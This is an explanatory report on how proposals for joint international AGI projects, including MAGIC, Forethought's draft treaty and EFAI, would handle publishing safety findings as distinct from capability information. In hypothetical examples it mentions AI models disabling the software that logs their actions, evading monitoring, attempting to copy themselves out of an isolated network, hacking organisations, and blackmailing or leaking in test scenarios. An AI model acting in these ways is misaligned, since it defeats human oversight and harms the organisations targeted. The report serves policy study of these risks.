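# What proposals for international and allied AGI projects say about publishing safety findings

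## Joint AGI projects and what they could publish about safety

A joint AGI project is an institution through which several states develop or research artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. Definitions of AGI vary, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, uses a demanding one, under which AI must be able to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply. Several researchers and policy institutes have proposed plans for such a project, none of which binds any government. Members of a joint project would want to keep secret how to build powerful AI, but the project would also produce findings about how to keep such AI safe, which people outside it could use. The plans are often unclear about how they would treat these safety findings.

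The plans fall into four groups. A closed single laboratory would concentrate the most advanced AI development in one secured facility and, in the strictest version, prohibit it everywhere else. European "CERN for AI" plans propose a shared public research centre for AI, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. Allied and middle-power projects would unite a limited group of states, either around the United States or among countries that trail both the United States and China. Joint safety institutes would let states study the risks of advanced AI together without building the most powerful systems. Forethought's newsletter note *An international project to develop AGI* separates such safety-only efforts from joint AGI projects, but they face the same choice about what to publish.

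### Why states would build AGI together

One motive for a joint project is to end the race to build AGI. Developers who compete to be first have a reason to cut corners on safety, and a project with a monopoly would have less reason to do so. Forethought argues that a developer without close rivals could pause once AI starts to improve very quickly, and that even a few months' pause might be very valuable. Its draft treaty would let member states train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Whether a joint project would end the race depends on who joins. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies because it expects democratic governments to reflect and compromise more than authoritarian ones, and expects a coalition to be less likely than a single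 democracy to turn authoritarian. It concedes that such a project is less likely than a UN-led one to include China, and that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict.

Cost is another motive. Forethought projects from current trends that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a real choice of technology. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's press release on a new European laboratory, similarly argues that no single European country or company can assemble the necessary computing power, capital, data and talent.

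However, Forethought wants the joint project to spend its pooled money on training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and admits that this would bring AGI sooner. It accepts the earlier date in exchange for developers being able to pause and resume development.

Many advocates also want to prevent any one state from controlling the technology. Forethought expects coalition members to insist on checks and balances, because each fears that the others will overpower it. Its plan spreads the data centres across the founding countries and gives all their leaders access to kill switches. But it also gives the United States 52% of the votes, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The other founders could block only decisions the plan classes as major, such as when to deploy a model. Forethought defends this arrangement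 as necessary to get the United States to join.

The note also lists serious drawbacks. A project of many governments could be slow and incompetent, and could fall behind its competitors. It would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would. More participants could also make secrets harder to keep, which matters for publication because a project that fears leaks from its own members has a reason to restrict everything it writes down. In the newsletter edition, the author has become more hesitant about the whole idea, and now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI do what its developers intend.

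### Safety findings and capability information

Capability information is knowledge that helps someone build a more powerful system. It includes training methods, model architectures (the designs of the networks) and model weights, which are the clearest example. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, dividing them among the founding members and allowing decryption only if two-thirds of those members agree.

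A safety finding is any of three outputs: alignment research, an evaluation result or an incident report.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, and on checking that they do. One example would be a technique that reads the activity inside a model to check whether it is answering honestly. The research usually produces methods that others can apply to their own models.

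An evaluation result is the outcome of a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might give a model ten simulated company networks to attack and find that it breaks into three. The result describes one model at one time. Readers may also be able to infer from it how far the laboratory has progressed, which is one reason a project might hesitate to publish it.

An incident report describes a harmful or unauthorised event involving a model, or a near miss, such as an attempted break-in that a safeguard blocked at the last moment. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* mentions AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that have tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments. A report on one such case would set out what the agent did, which safeguards failed and how the operators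 stopped it.

Safety research can overlap with information a project would want to withhold. A paper on making models honest may describe a training method that also makes them more capable, and a full incident report may show readers how to repeat the attack. A plan to publish "safety research" and withhold "capabilities" does not yet cover such cases.

### Publication, sharing and reporting

Publishing means releasing findings to everyone. Plans for joint projects also refer to sharing and transparency, but these terms can describe arrangements in which the public learns nothing.

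Suppose that testers at a joint laboratory find that in 6 of 100 trials, an unreleased model switched off the software that records its actions. The laboratory shares this finding when it sends it to the member states. Their experts might receive the transcripts and access to the model, under a duty of secrecy, so that they can repeat the trials. The laboratory reports the finding when it notifies an authority, such as a regulator or an international inspectorate with the power to halt the training. This notice can be short and permanently confidential. The laboratory publishes the finding when it releases a paper that anyone can read. The paper might give the failure rate and the test design but leave out how the laboratory trained the model.

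The laboratory could do all of this on one day, or it could report within hours and never publish. Publication is the only step that can't be undone. Whether the laboratory publishes matters most to people outside the membership. If a company in a non-member state runs its models under similar recording software, it would learn of the weakness only from the paper.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available on Government.nl, keeps public release fairly distinct from sharing among companies and governments. Nine heads of state and government and nine AI companies signed it on 9 November. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a repository that the public can consult. The repository could hold stress-test results or protocols for red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.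 The language on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information among companies and governments, but they do not promise to publish it.

The declaration does not define "non-sensitive" or say who decides what it covers. A government and a company could both sign in good faith and then disagree about whether an awkward test result counts as non-sensitive. Although the declaration does not create a joint laboratory, the drafters of a joint project would face the same problem with more at stake, because their evaluations would concern the most powerful systems that the members possess.

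### Four questions for every proposal

A publication rule is what a proposal says about which findings the project releases, to whom and on what condition. Four questions bring out the rule, or show that the proposal has none:

1. What does the project release? A rule for research papers may not cover evaluation results, and neither of these implies anything about incident reports.
2. To whom does it release them? The answer may be the public, the member states or an authority.
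3. What is the default, that is, what happens to a finding when nobody decides otherwise?
4. Who decides a dispute?

A project's default rule on publication can matter more than the exceptions to it. An open default lets a paper come out unless somebody stops it, while a closed default holds the paper until somebody approves it, so an overworked reviewer can keep it unpublished without ever refusing it. Two projects with the same list of secret subjects could therefore publish very different amounts.

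Some plans set the default level of access for a whole research programme instead of for each finding. They assign the programme to a security tier, which fixes who may see its work. The decisive choice therefore comes early, possibly before anyone knows what the programme will discover.

The fourth question is who decides whether the project releases a disputed finding. It could be a director, a committee of scientists or the member states by vote. They would probably decide differently, since scientists may care most about whether others can check the work, while governments may care more about what a rival could learn from it. A general voting rule only partly answers the question. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, expressly requires a two-thirds vote to release model weights, but that rule does not settle who reads a draft paper.

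A proposal is silent on a kind of safety finding if its text contains no rule on releasing findings of that kind. A plan may set out in detail how researchers publish and still be silent on incidents. Silence leaves open whether the project would release the finding. A plan for a heavily guarded laboratory does not forbid alignment papers if it never mentions them, and praise for openness in a preamble does not commit a project to releasing a particular test result.

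### What governments have agreed

Governments reached several AI agreements between October and early December 2026. None of those described here sets up a joint project with AGI as its stated goal, though one sets up a joint laboratory.

The agreements of October and November address other subjects. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI and widen researchers' access to advanced computing. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that participants in the declaration of 15 November want to protect sensitive technologies, including the knowledge needed to produce them, from theft and illicit transfer. Several states thus agree on keeping capability information closed, but they have no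 joint laboratory. The Paris Declaration has the opposite emphasis and a different membership. The United Kingdom signed it and also attended the San Francisco ceremony, but BetaKit noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed in Paris, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

The United States and China have made only a general pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China had already gathered a larger group in July, when 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes it as an intergovernmental body for cooperation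 and governance, so it is a forum rather than an AI developer.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closest. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December. The Élysée presents it as a non-profit research laboratory "based on open science". Private partners, including the chip company AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of computing on graphics processors a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. The first phase is worth somewhat more than €1 billion, roughly a thousandth of what Forethought expects a single leading training run to cost by 2030.

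Whether EFAI counts as a joint AGI project depends on how one reads its aims. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory for frontier AI models, the most advanced of their time. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* lists its research directions as models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, and does not include general intelligence. It is safer to describe EFAI as a joint AI laboratory that could move towards AGI if its management chose to.

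Its publication rule is also unfinished. The founders want open science and also want new companies to exploit some of the results. Libnanews points out that the launch document sets no licences for publishing results, models or weights, so the commitment to openness does not yet distinguish safety findings from capability information. An advisory committee will help choose the management, the first lines of research and the rules for allocating public computing time, but Libnanews does not list publication disputes among the committee's tasks. The laboratory itself will recruit the researchers and select the projects. A consortium of the participating states will be its shareholder, and the organisers plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

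## The argument for publishing safety findings while withholding capabilities

The case for releasing safety findings from an otherwise closed project rests on four claims. The first is that developers outside the project need the findings, because they run powerful models too. The second is that member states and the public need them to hold the project to account. The third is that the project can state the findings without giving away capability information, and the fourth is that somebody can tell the two apart before release. The third claim matters most because it determines whether a closed project could safely publish at all, and it also has the most evidence against it.

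### Bostrom and the OpenAI Charter

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately assessed openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Openness about science and code worried him most in the long term because it lets competitors catch up, and a leader with close rivals cannot easily pause to finish its safety controls. Close competition would also put a developer at a disadvantage if it chose a safe design that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

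Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it did not spill over too much into other forms of openness, though he did not specify how much would be too much. He also wanted outside researchers to contribute to safety work where they could do so without learning too much sensitive information. He was ambivalent about openness on capabilities, since it would help governments and societies prepare but might also intensify the race. His ambivalence is relevant to publishing evaluation results, because many of them describe what a model can do.

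In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that the AI safety community disagreed about the answer. *Clopen AI* cites an earlier version of Bostrom's paper.

OpenAI took a similar position in its 2018 charter. It was then publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. These forecasts set no default for whether to publish a given paper, and "sharing" could mean something less than release to everyone. The charter is also a weak guide to OpenAI's present policy. OpenAI (2026) now lists five principles that guide its work, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports that these put more weight than the charter did on social and economic questions,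 such as who benefits from automation.

### Who needs the findings

The need for a project's safety findings among outside developers depends on how many of those developers there are. If one laboratory had a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, few people outside it could apply its research. An alliance that competed with other states would have many outside developers who could, and some of them might build dangerous systems whether or not they had the alliance's safety techniques.

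A method of controlling an AI system may also depend on the details of that system, a possibility Bostrom considered. In that case, a paper on the method might be of little use to anyone else unless it described the model's architecture, which would give away capability information.

Accountability is a separate reason to publish. Bostrom suggested that developers can deceive themselves more easily about how safe a system is than about how capable it is, because they get more objective feedback on capability. Outsiders could correct this bias. If findings were shared only confidentially, member governments could provide some of this scrutiny, but the public and non-member states could not.

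A headline score would not be enough for this purpose. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark (a standard test) in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. They calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. Readers therefore need to know how a test works and which errors the model made. Accountability conflicts with secrecy here, because the more of this information a project publishes, the more likely it is to reveal something about the model itself.

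### An alignment method that made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard it can be to separate safety findings from capabilities. People rate a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 as a contribution to alignment, although he did not regard all such work as automatically beneficial.

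RLHF also made models more useful. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* pointed out that an OpenAI system with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as another with 175 billion. The post recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities. RLHF is both alignment research and a training method for building better products, so a project would have published it under a rule of releasing all alignment research but kept it secret under a rule of withholding all training methods.

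Researchers still disagreed about the consequences after the products reached the market. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant guessed that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Someone replied that simpler training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. A commenter attributed the excitement to a free and convenient chat interface. One participant estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. These figures are guesses, and nobody in the exchange had a way to isolate RLHF's contribution.

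Christiano also argued that other people would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. A critic replied that, if so, his research had also done little for alignment. The response was that doing something earlier, and in a different way, can matter a lot. For a joint project, this means the harm from publishing a method depends partly on how soon rivals would discover it themselves. A reviewer would have to estimate this in advance, with less evidence than the people arguing about ChatGPT had.

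Some alignment research is easier to divide into parts to publish and parts to withhold. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a method for producing safe answers to harmful questions and compares it with other methods. The researchers withhold the weights of the model components they call "unsafe", to avoid making harmful capabilities easier to obtain. They could do this fairly easily because their base models and datasets were already public. A closed laboratory would often find this harder because it would also want to hide the design of the models it studied.

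### How closely safety scores track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured one form of overlap between safety and capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They used the first principal component of these scores, the weighted combination that varied most across the models, as a general capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.

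They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They arranged the safety scores so that higher meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 0.40 as low. The table shows some of the results.

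| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
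| GCG attacks | Resisting automatically generated attack text | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing. Benchmarks of human preference, which RLHF trains models to satisfy, were among those correlated with capability.

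However, the study did not measure what a rival would learn from a published finding. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better, but a paper about TruthfulQA could contain nothing that would help anyone build a more capable model.

The correlations are more directly relevant to publishing scores. If a benchmark tracks capability closely, publishing a project's score also gives rivals a rough idea of how advanced its model is. A strongly negative correlation is just as revealing, because a very poor biosecurity score would suggest a very capable model. Scores that correlate only weakly with capability would reveal less.

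Ren and colleagues also found that intuitive arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and complained that work often counts as safety research merely because a safety team produced it. Results could also depend on the choice of measure. Two common ways of checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of about 0.96 and 0.20, because the first partly measures accuracy itself. The study left out several areas without established benchmarks, including transparency (understanding what happens inside a model), so it provides no evidence on some of the alignment research that a joint project might most want to release.

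Later work supports the general finding but complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other tests of the same concept. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or wrongly refuse harmless ones, were exceptions. The results held for models from before and after October 2024. The results on bias differ somewhat from those of Ren and colleagues, whose earlier study found mostly low correlations.

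Wang and colleagues found a less regular pattern among AI agents when they compared the behaviour of up to 21 models with a combined score from two knowledge tests. Models with more knowledge tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had almost no correlation (0.08) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. When the researchers added more models, the two safety correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34 respectively, so neither is reliable enough to base a rule on. Models from different companies with similar knowledge scores differed in safety, which suggests that developers can change safety without changing general knowledge much.

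*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability by more than general progress would predict. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites the MASK benchmark, on which honesty did not correlate with general capability. These findings suggest that a project could publish some safety scores without revealing much about its overall progress. The correlations don't show whether it could also publish the methods behind those scores.

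### Publishing nearly everything, or very little

Some of the evidence supports going further and publishing almost everything. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety claims need much stronger evidence than ordinary claims about performance, and calls for "full transparency of methods" and systematic attempts to make systems fail. On this view, if a paper hides how the laboratory trained its model, readers have to take the result on trust. Secrecy would also exclude outside experts, who Bostrom suggested may be more willing than a developer's own staff to work on safety for the public good.

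But outsiders who can study a system can also help make it more effective. Bostrom pointed out that openness helps only if safety work gains more from outsiders' participation than capability work does. He thought this was plausible but did not claim to have shown it. Full transparency would also be hard to reconcile with a closed project, because such a project exists to protect the methods behind its strongest models.

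The opposite position is that the project should publish very little, because any finding may help a rival. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that even a demonstration of a model turning against its overseers could advance capabilities, since a realistic one would need many of the same ingredients as a dangerous system. MAGIC, a proposal for a single closed laboratory, concedes that safer designs could also raise capabilities. Reviewers also cannot always remove the harmful part of a finding. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a model's ability to teach chemistry can also help someone cause harm.

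Christiano answered this worry by arguing that safety research contributes only a small part of total progress in capabilities, because relatively few people do it and they are not trying to speed up AI. This is persuasive for a field in which many companies work on similar systems, but less so for a joint project with a long lead, where one paper might contain something that no rival knows. Still, a rival that never receives a safety technique may build its system without it. The case for near-total secrecy is therefore strongest when the project is far ahead and its competitors are unlikely to use what it publishes.

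### What a publication rule would need

If only some safety findings can be separated from capabilities, the project would have to judge each finding by its content, whichever team produced it. Reviewers would need to ask whether a method makes models more capable or cheaper to build, and how soon others would find it. They would also need to ask what an evaluation result reveals about the model's overall capability. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety evaluation's correlation with capability, and a project could use these figures in its reviews.

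The rule would also have to let the project publish part of a finding, such as a technique without the dangerous weights. If a method is useful for both safety and capabilities, the project might share it confidentially with outside developers who need it. The public would then learn nothing, so accountability would require the project to at least disclose that it had withheld a finding and give a general reason.

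Projects should review their decisions to withhold research, because a method that gives a project an advantage this year may be common knowledge in three. Bostrom observed that information released long before the most advanced systems arrive might have spread by then anyway, so early openness has less of a downside. Decisions to publish may also need review. Ren and colleagues found that some older robustness tests, which may once have measured something distinct from capability, now mostly track it, so a project that began by publishing such scores might later have reason to stop.

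Finally, the rule needs a default for findings on which reviewers cannot agree. With an open default, they would have published RLHF unless someone showed that it would help rivals, while with a closed default they would have kept it secret until someone showed that it would not. Even its own developers could hardly have shown that RLHF would not help rivals.

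## Closed laboratories that release research only after vetting

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, which would keep its research internal until reviewers approved its release. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (the authors suggested 10<sup>24</sup>). Forethought's draft treaty requires approval only above a threshold a thousand times higher. MAGIC would therefore have exclusive rights to far more training runs, and its publication rule would determine what everyone else learned from them.

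MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and redesign them so that people could understand how they work and predict their limits. They would first try to match existing capabilities with a system they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable systems, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs. Much of their work would be alignment research, so a rule on releasing MAGIC's research would largely apply to safety findings.

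The laboratory would be one of the most secure facilities on Earth. Its hardware would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments, under strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign non-compete and non-disclosure agreements, and penalties for disclosing classified information would include imprisonment. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, as evidence that secrecy on this scale can last. That project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The proposal also cites CERN as a precedent for concentrating unique equipment in one place. CERN does share equipment this way, but the proposal's source is a CERN news item about an experiment that released data to the public, so the example hardly supports keeping results secret.

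### Why MAGIC would vet its research

Hausenloy and colleagues want to vet research because a safer design could also be more efficient. Today's large models are "black boxes", meaning nobody can follow most of their internal computations. One way to make a system safer is to shrink the black box and do the rest of the work with parts that people can inspect. To keep the system as capable, researchers would have to make the smaller black box more efficient.

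Suppose researchers at MAGIC find a method that lets an opaque model with 10 billion parameters do work that used to need 100 billion. Inside MAGIC, this would shrink the part of the system that nobody understands. But someone outside could apply it to a 100-billion-parameter model and get a much more capable system. The authors conclude that research at MAGIC "should be thoroughly vetted" before the laboratory shares it with other researchers, including those from signatory countries.

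This is a reasonable worry. RLHF had a similar effect when it let a small OpenAI model perform as well as one more than a hundred times its size. The ban on large training runs would make the problem worse, because it uses computing power as a stand-in for capability. The MAGIC proposal would lower the limit over time because more efficient algorithms could weaken this link. It does not connect this to publication, but if MAGIC published a method for getting more capability out of less computing, developers elsewhere could build more powerful models without crossing the legal limit.

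However, the argument covers only some of the research that MAGIC would vet. A paper on how to detect when a model is lying, or a proof that a particular safeguard cannot work, may not make a model any less of a black box. The vetting rule applies to all research at MAGIC, whether or not it carries the risk that motivated the rule. Reviewers who focused on that risk could clear many papers quickly, but the rule doesn't require them to.

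### What the rule leaves open

The proposal does not say who would vet the research. It could be other scientists at the laboratory, its director or representatives of the member states. The proposal also sets no standard for approval, no deadline and no appeal procedure for researchers. It does give criteria for choosing the laboratory's researchers: expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation.

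Some of these omissions are understandable in a short paper presented as "one positive vision of the future" that leaves the legislation for the ban to others. But the missing details would largely determine how much MAGIC published. For example, a panel of scientists might have to approve a paper within 30 days unless it could identify a specific danger, or every member government might have to consent, with no time limit. Both would count as thorough vetting, but under the second MAGIC might publish almost nothing.

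MAGIC's security arrangements would also make vetting harder. To judge whether a paper would help someone build a more powerful system, a reviewer needs to know what other teams have discovered, since two harmless-looking results may be dangerous together. Compartments exist to keep most staff from knowing this, so only a few senior people could review papers properly, and they would probably have other work to do. The penalties would also encourage caution, because a scientist who discloses too much could go to prison, while the authors propose no penalty for a reviewer who holds back a useful safety technique for years.

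The paper does not discuss evaluation results or incident reports. The vetting rule might cover an evaluation that researchers write up as a study, but the authors do not mention releasing test results on their own. They also do not explain what would happen if, for example, a model tried to copy itself out of the isolated network, and they do not require the laboratory to tell its member states or the public. If the details were classified, a scientist who revealed them could be imprisoned, and the authors include no exception for whistleblowers.

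Hausenloy and colleagues are more demanding towards developers outside MAGIC. In a footnote, they suggest a second, lower limit on computing power, above which national authorities would require "stringent reporting" and regular audits. They set no similar duty for MAGIC, although it would have the most powerful models. In their conclusion, they mention that MAGIC could be complemented by an auditing mechanism like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or by a scientific observatory modelled on the UN's climate panel. Either body might publish findings about the laboratory, but the paper does not give it that task or guarantee it access.

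### What member states would receive

Membership would not guarantee access to MAGIC's research, since the vetting rule explicitly covers researchers from signatory countries. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that states would still have strong reasons to join, because members would get economic benefits and a safer world.

Members would also get scientific products. The authors expect MAGIC to begin with narrow AI systems for particular scientific problems, and hope for advances such as a cure for cancer. They want the laboratory to verify that these outputs are safe before releasing them, then share them fairly among the members. A government could therefore receive a new cancer treatment from MAGIC without seeing a paper on how the laboratory controls its models.

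This would limit member governments' ability to hold the project to account, because their experts might have to wait for the same approval as everyone else. The authors probably need some restriction like this, because they want as many countries as possible to join and each new member could leak research. They propose that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. They do not say whether members outside the research group would at least receive a summary of the risks.

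### Safety research outside the laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that "centralization and suppression of AI safety research could prove to be inefficient" and limit innovation. They expect that a variety of approaches and research groups would make faster progress on safety. This is a serious drawback for their plan, because MAGIC would halt its own development whenever it could not prove a system safe. Slower safety research would therefore delay the benefits and might make it harder to keep states committed to the ban.

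The authors suggest replacing the single site with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They accept that this would make security and control harder. It would also raise the question of whether MAGIC must vet work before sharing it between laboratories in the network, since the vetting rule applies to sharing with "other researchers". If so, vetting could slow the exchange of ideas that the network was supposed to encourage.

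A footnote leaves more room for openness by placing some AI safety research outside MAGIC. It gives three examples: mechanistic interpretability (working out what a model's internal computations do), formal proofs that a system will stay within set limits, and eventually value alignment (making AI act on human values). The vetting rule covers only work done at MAGIC, so it would not stop these researchers from publishing. However, the authors do not explicitly say that outside researchers may publish, and the single sentence in the footnote is not a publication policy.

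Outside researchers would also depend on MAGIC to test their ideas. They could legally train only models below the computing limit, and a method that reveals deception in a small model may fail in a larger one that only MAGIC could train. The results of MAGIC's tests would be subject to vetting, so the inventors of a safety method might learn late, or never, whether it worked on the systems where it mattered most.

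The laboratory could reduce this problem by sharing only limited results. It might tell the inventors that their method missed a third of the deceptive answers in a large model, without describing the model's design. Even this would reveal something about what MAGIC had built, but probably much less than a full paper would. The MAGIC proposal does not discuss partial release.

### Proving a finding safe

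Under another description of MAGIC, the laboratory would share research breakthroughs with the outside world only once they were "proven demonstrably safe". Vetting could end in approval despite some remaining risk, whereas this condition requires proof of safety. It also concerns sharing with the outside world, while the paper requires vetting even before researchers in member states see the work.

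A safety test of this kind makes more sense for an AI system than for a research finding. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) gave examples of what a developer might have to show before building a powerful system. Its staff might need to understand how the system reaches its conclusions, have a convincing case that it cannot deceive people on its own, and show that getting round its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. He compared this with nuclear regulation, where a reactor's operator must show that the risk to people living nearby stays below a fixed limit. He conceded that experts do not yet know how to demonstrate that an AI system is safe. Still, testers can examine a system's behaviour, and the operator can often withdraw the system if the testers turn out to be wrong.

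Reviewers cannot test a research paper in the same way, because whether it causes harm depends on who reads it, what models they have and what other people discover later. To prove a paper safe, reviewers would need to rule out harmful use by any future reader, and they could not recall the paper if they were wrong. If they applied the condition literally, they could release very little technical work.

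Requiring papers to be demonstrably safe before release would especially restrict research about failures. An attacker could learn from a paper on how a model evaded its monitoring software, so reviewers could hardly call it demonstrably safe. The requirement also leaves out the harm from keeping the paper secret, such as an accident at a company using the same software. Under a better standard, reviewers would weigh the likely harm from releasing a paper against the likely harm from withholding it, although both would be hard to estimate.

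Miotti's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), cites the MAGIC proposal and describes a restriction on "godlike AI systems" that would last until "experts and policymakers are confident" that people can develop and deploy them safely. Confidence is a lower bar than proof, but the treaty at least indicates whose confidence counts. However, this is again a condition for building and using systems, so a reviewer could not use it to decide when to release a paper.

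### What companies and regulators would need

The best argument for keeping MAGIC's research closed by default is that its monopoly would leave few outsiders able to use its findings. *Taking control* weakens this argument because Miotti would let companies continue some risky development. He proposes two limits on computing power. Only MAGIC could train models above the upper limit. Between the two limits, companies could develop a model if they gave a regulator certified by MAGIC positive evidence that it was safe. Most AI development would fall below the lower limit, and MAGIC would not interfere with it.

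Companies in the middle group would need good ways to show that their models were safe, and regulators would need to know whether to believe them. Miotti suggests that MAGIC could develop evaluations that provide such evidence, along with safeguards and numerical estimates of risk. His system would benefit from this work only if MAGIC shared at least part of it, because companies would need to see the evaluations to pass them. MAGIC could publish the evaluations or send them confidentially to regulators and companies. Miotti does not say which, and *Taking control* contains no rule on releasing MAGIC's research.

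Miotti does provide for some sharing among governments. Signatories to the treaty would meet at least once a year, partly to exchange information about the risks of advanced AI. States that joined MAGIC would also gain access to technical expertise, which he presents as an incentive to join. If that expertise included safety techniques, MAGIC would have a reason not to publish them, because states would gain less from joining if the techniques were public. But the developers who most needed the techniques might be in countries that stayed out, because MAGIC's members could not directly stop them from building powerful models.

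Miotti's arrangements for emergencies mainly concern reporting. Officials would monitor AI development, pass warnings to MAGIC and the relevant authorities, and order a halt if the danger became too great, and they would practise this regularly. He also suggests national laws to protect whistleblowers who report dangers. These measures could get a warning to the right people within hours, but they do not require anyone to publish an account of what went wrong. Miotti argues that MAGIC would allow "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but if the reports were confidential, voters would have little way to judge how well their governments provided it.

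### A Narrow Path and GUARD

ControlAI, Miotti's organisation, presented a longer plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It has three phases. First, countries would adopt laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. Then they would build international institutions to keep those controls in place despite rivalry between states. Finally, researchers would develop the science needed to build very powerful AI under human control. The plan's international laboratory is called GUARD.

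The launch summary of *A Narrow Path* contains no rule on releasing research and names no body to decide disputes about release. A summary could easily leave out such details, so this is not enough to classify the plan as a silent proposal.

The aims of the last phase include a science of measuring intelligence and methods for engineering AI that is safe by design, which suggests why some openness would be useful. Measurements are most useful when laboratories and regulators can all use the same method, so they need to know what it is. GUARD could publish its measuring methods while keeping its own models' scores secret. Outsiders could then test their own systems, but they would still have to rely on GUARD's account of how its models performed.

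## European "CERN for AI" plans: open by default, with a restricted tier

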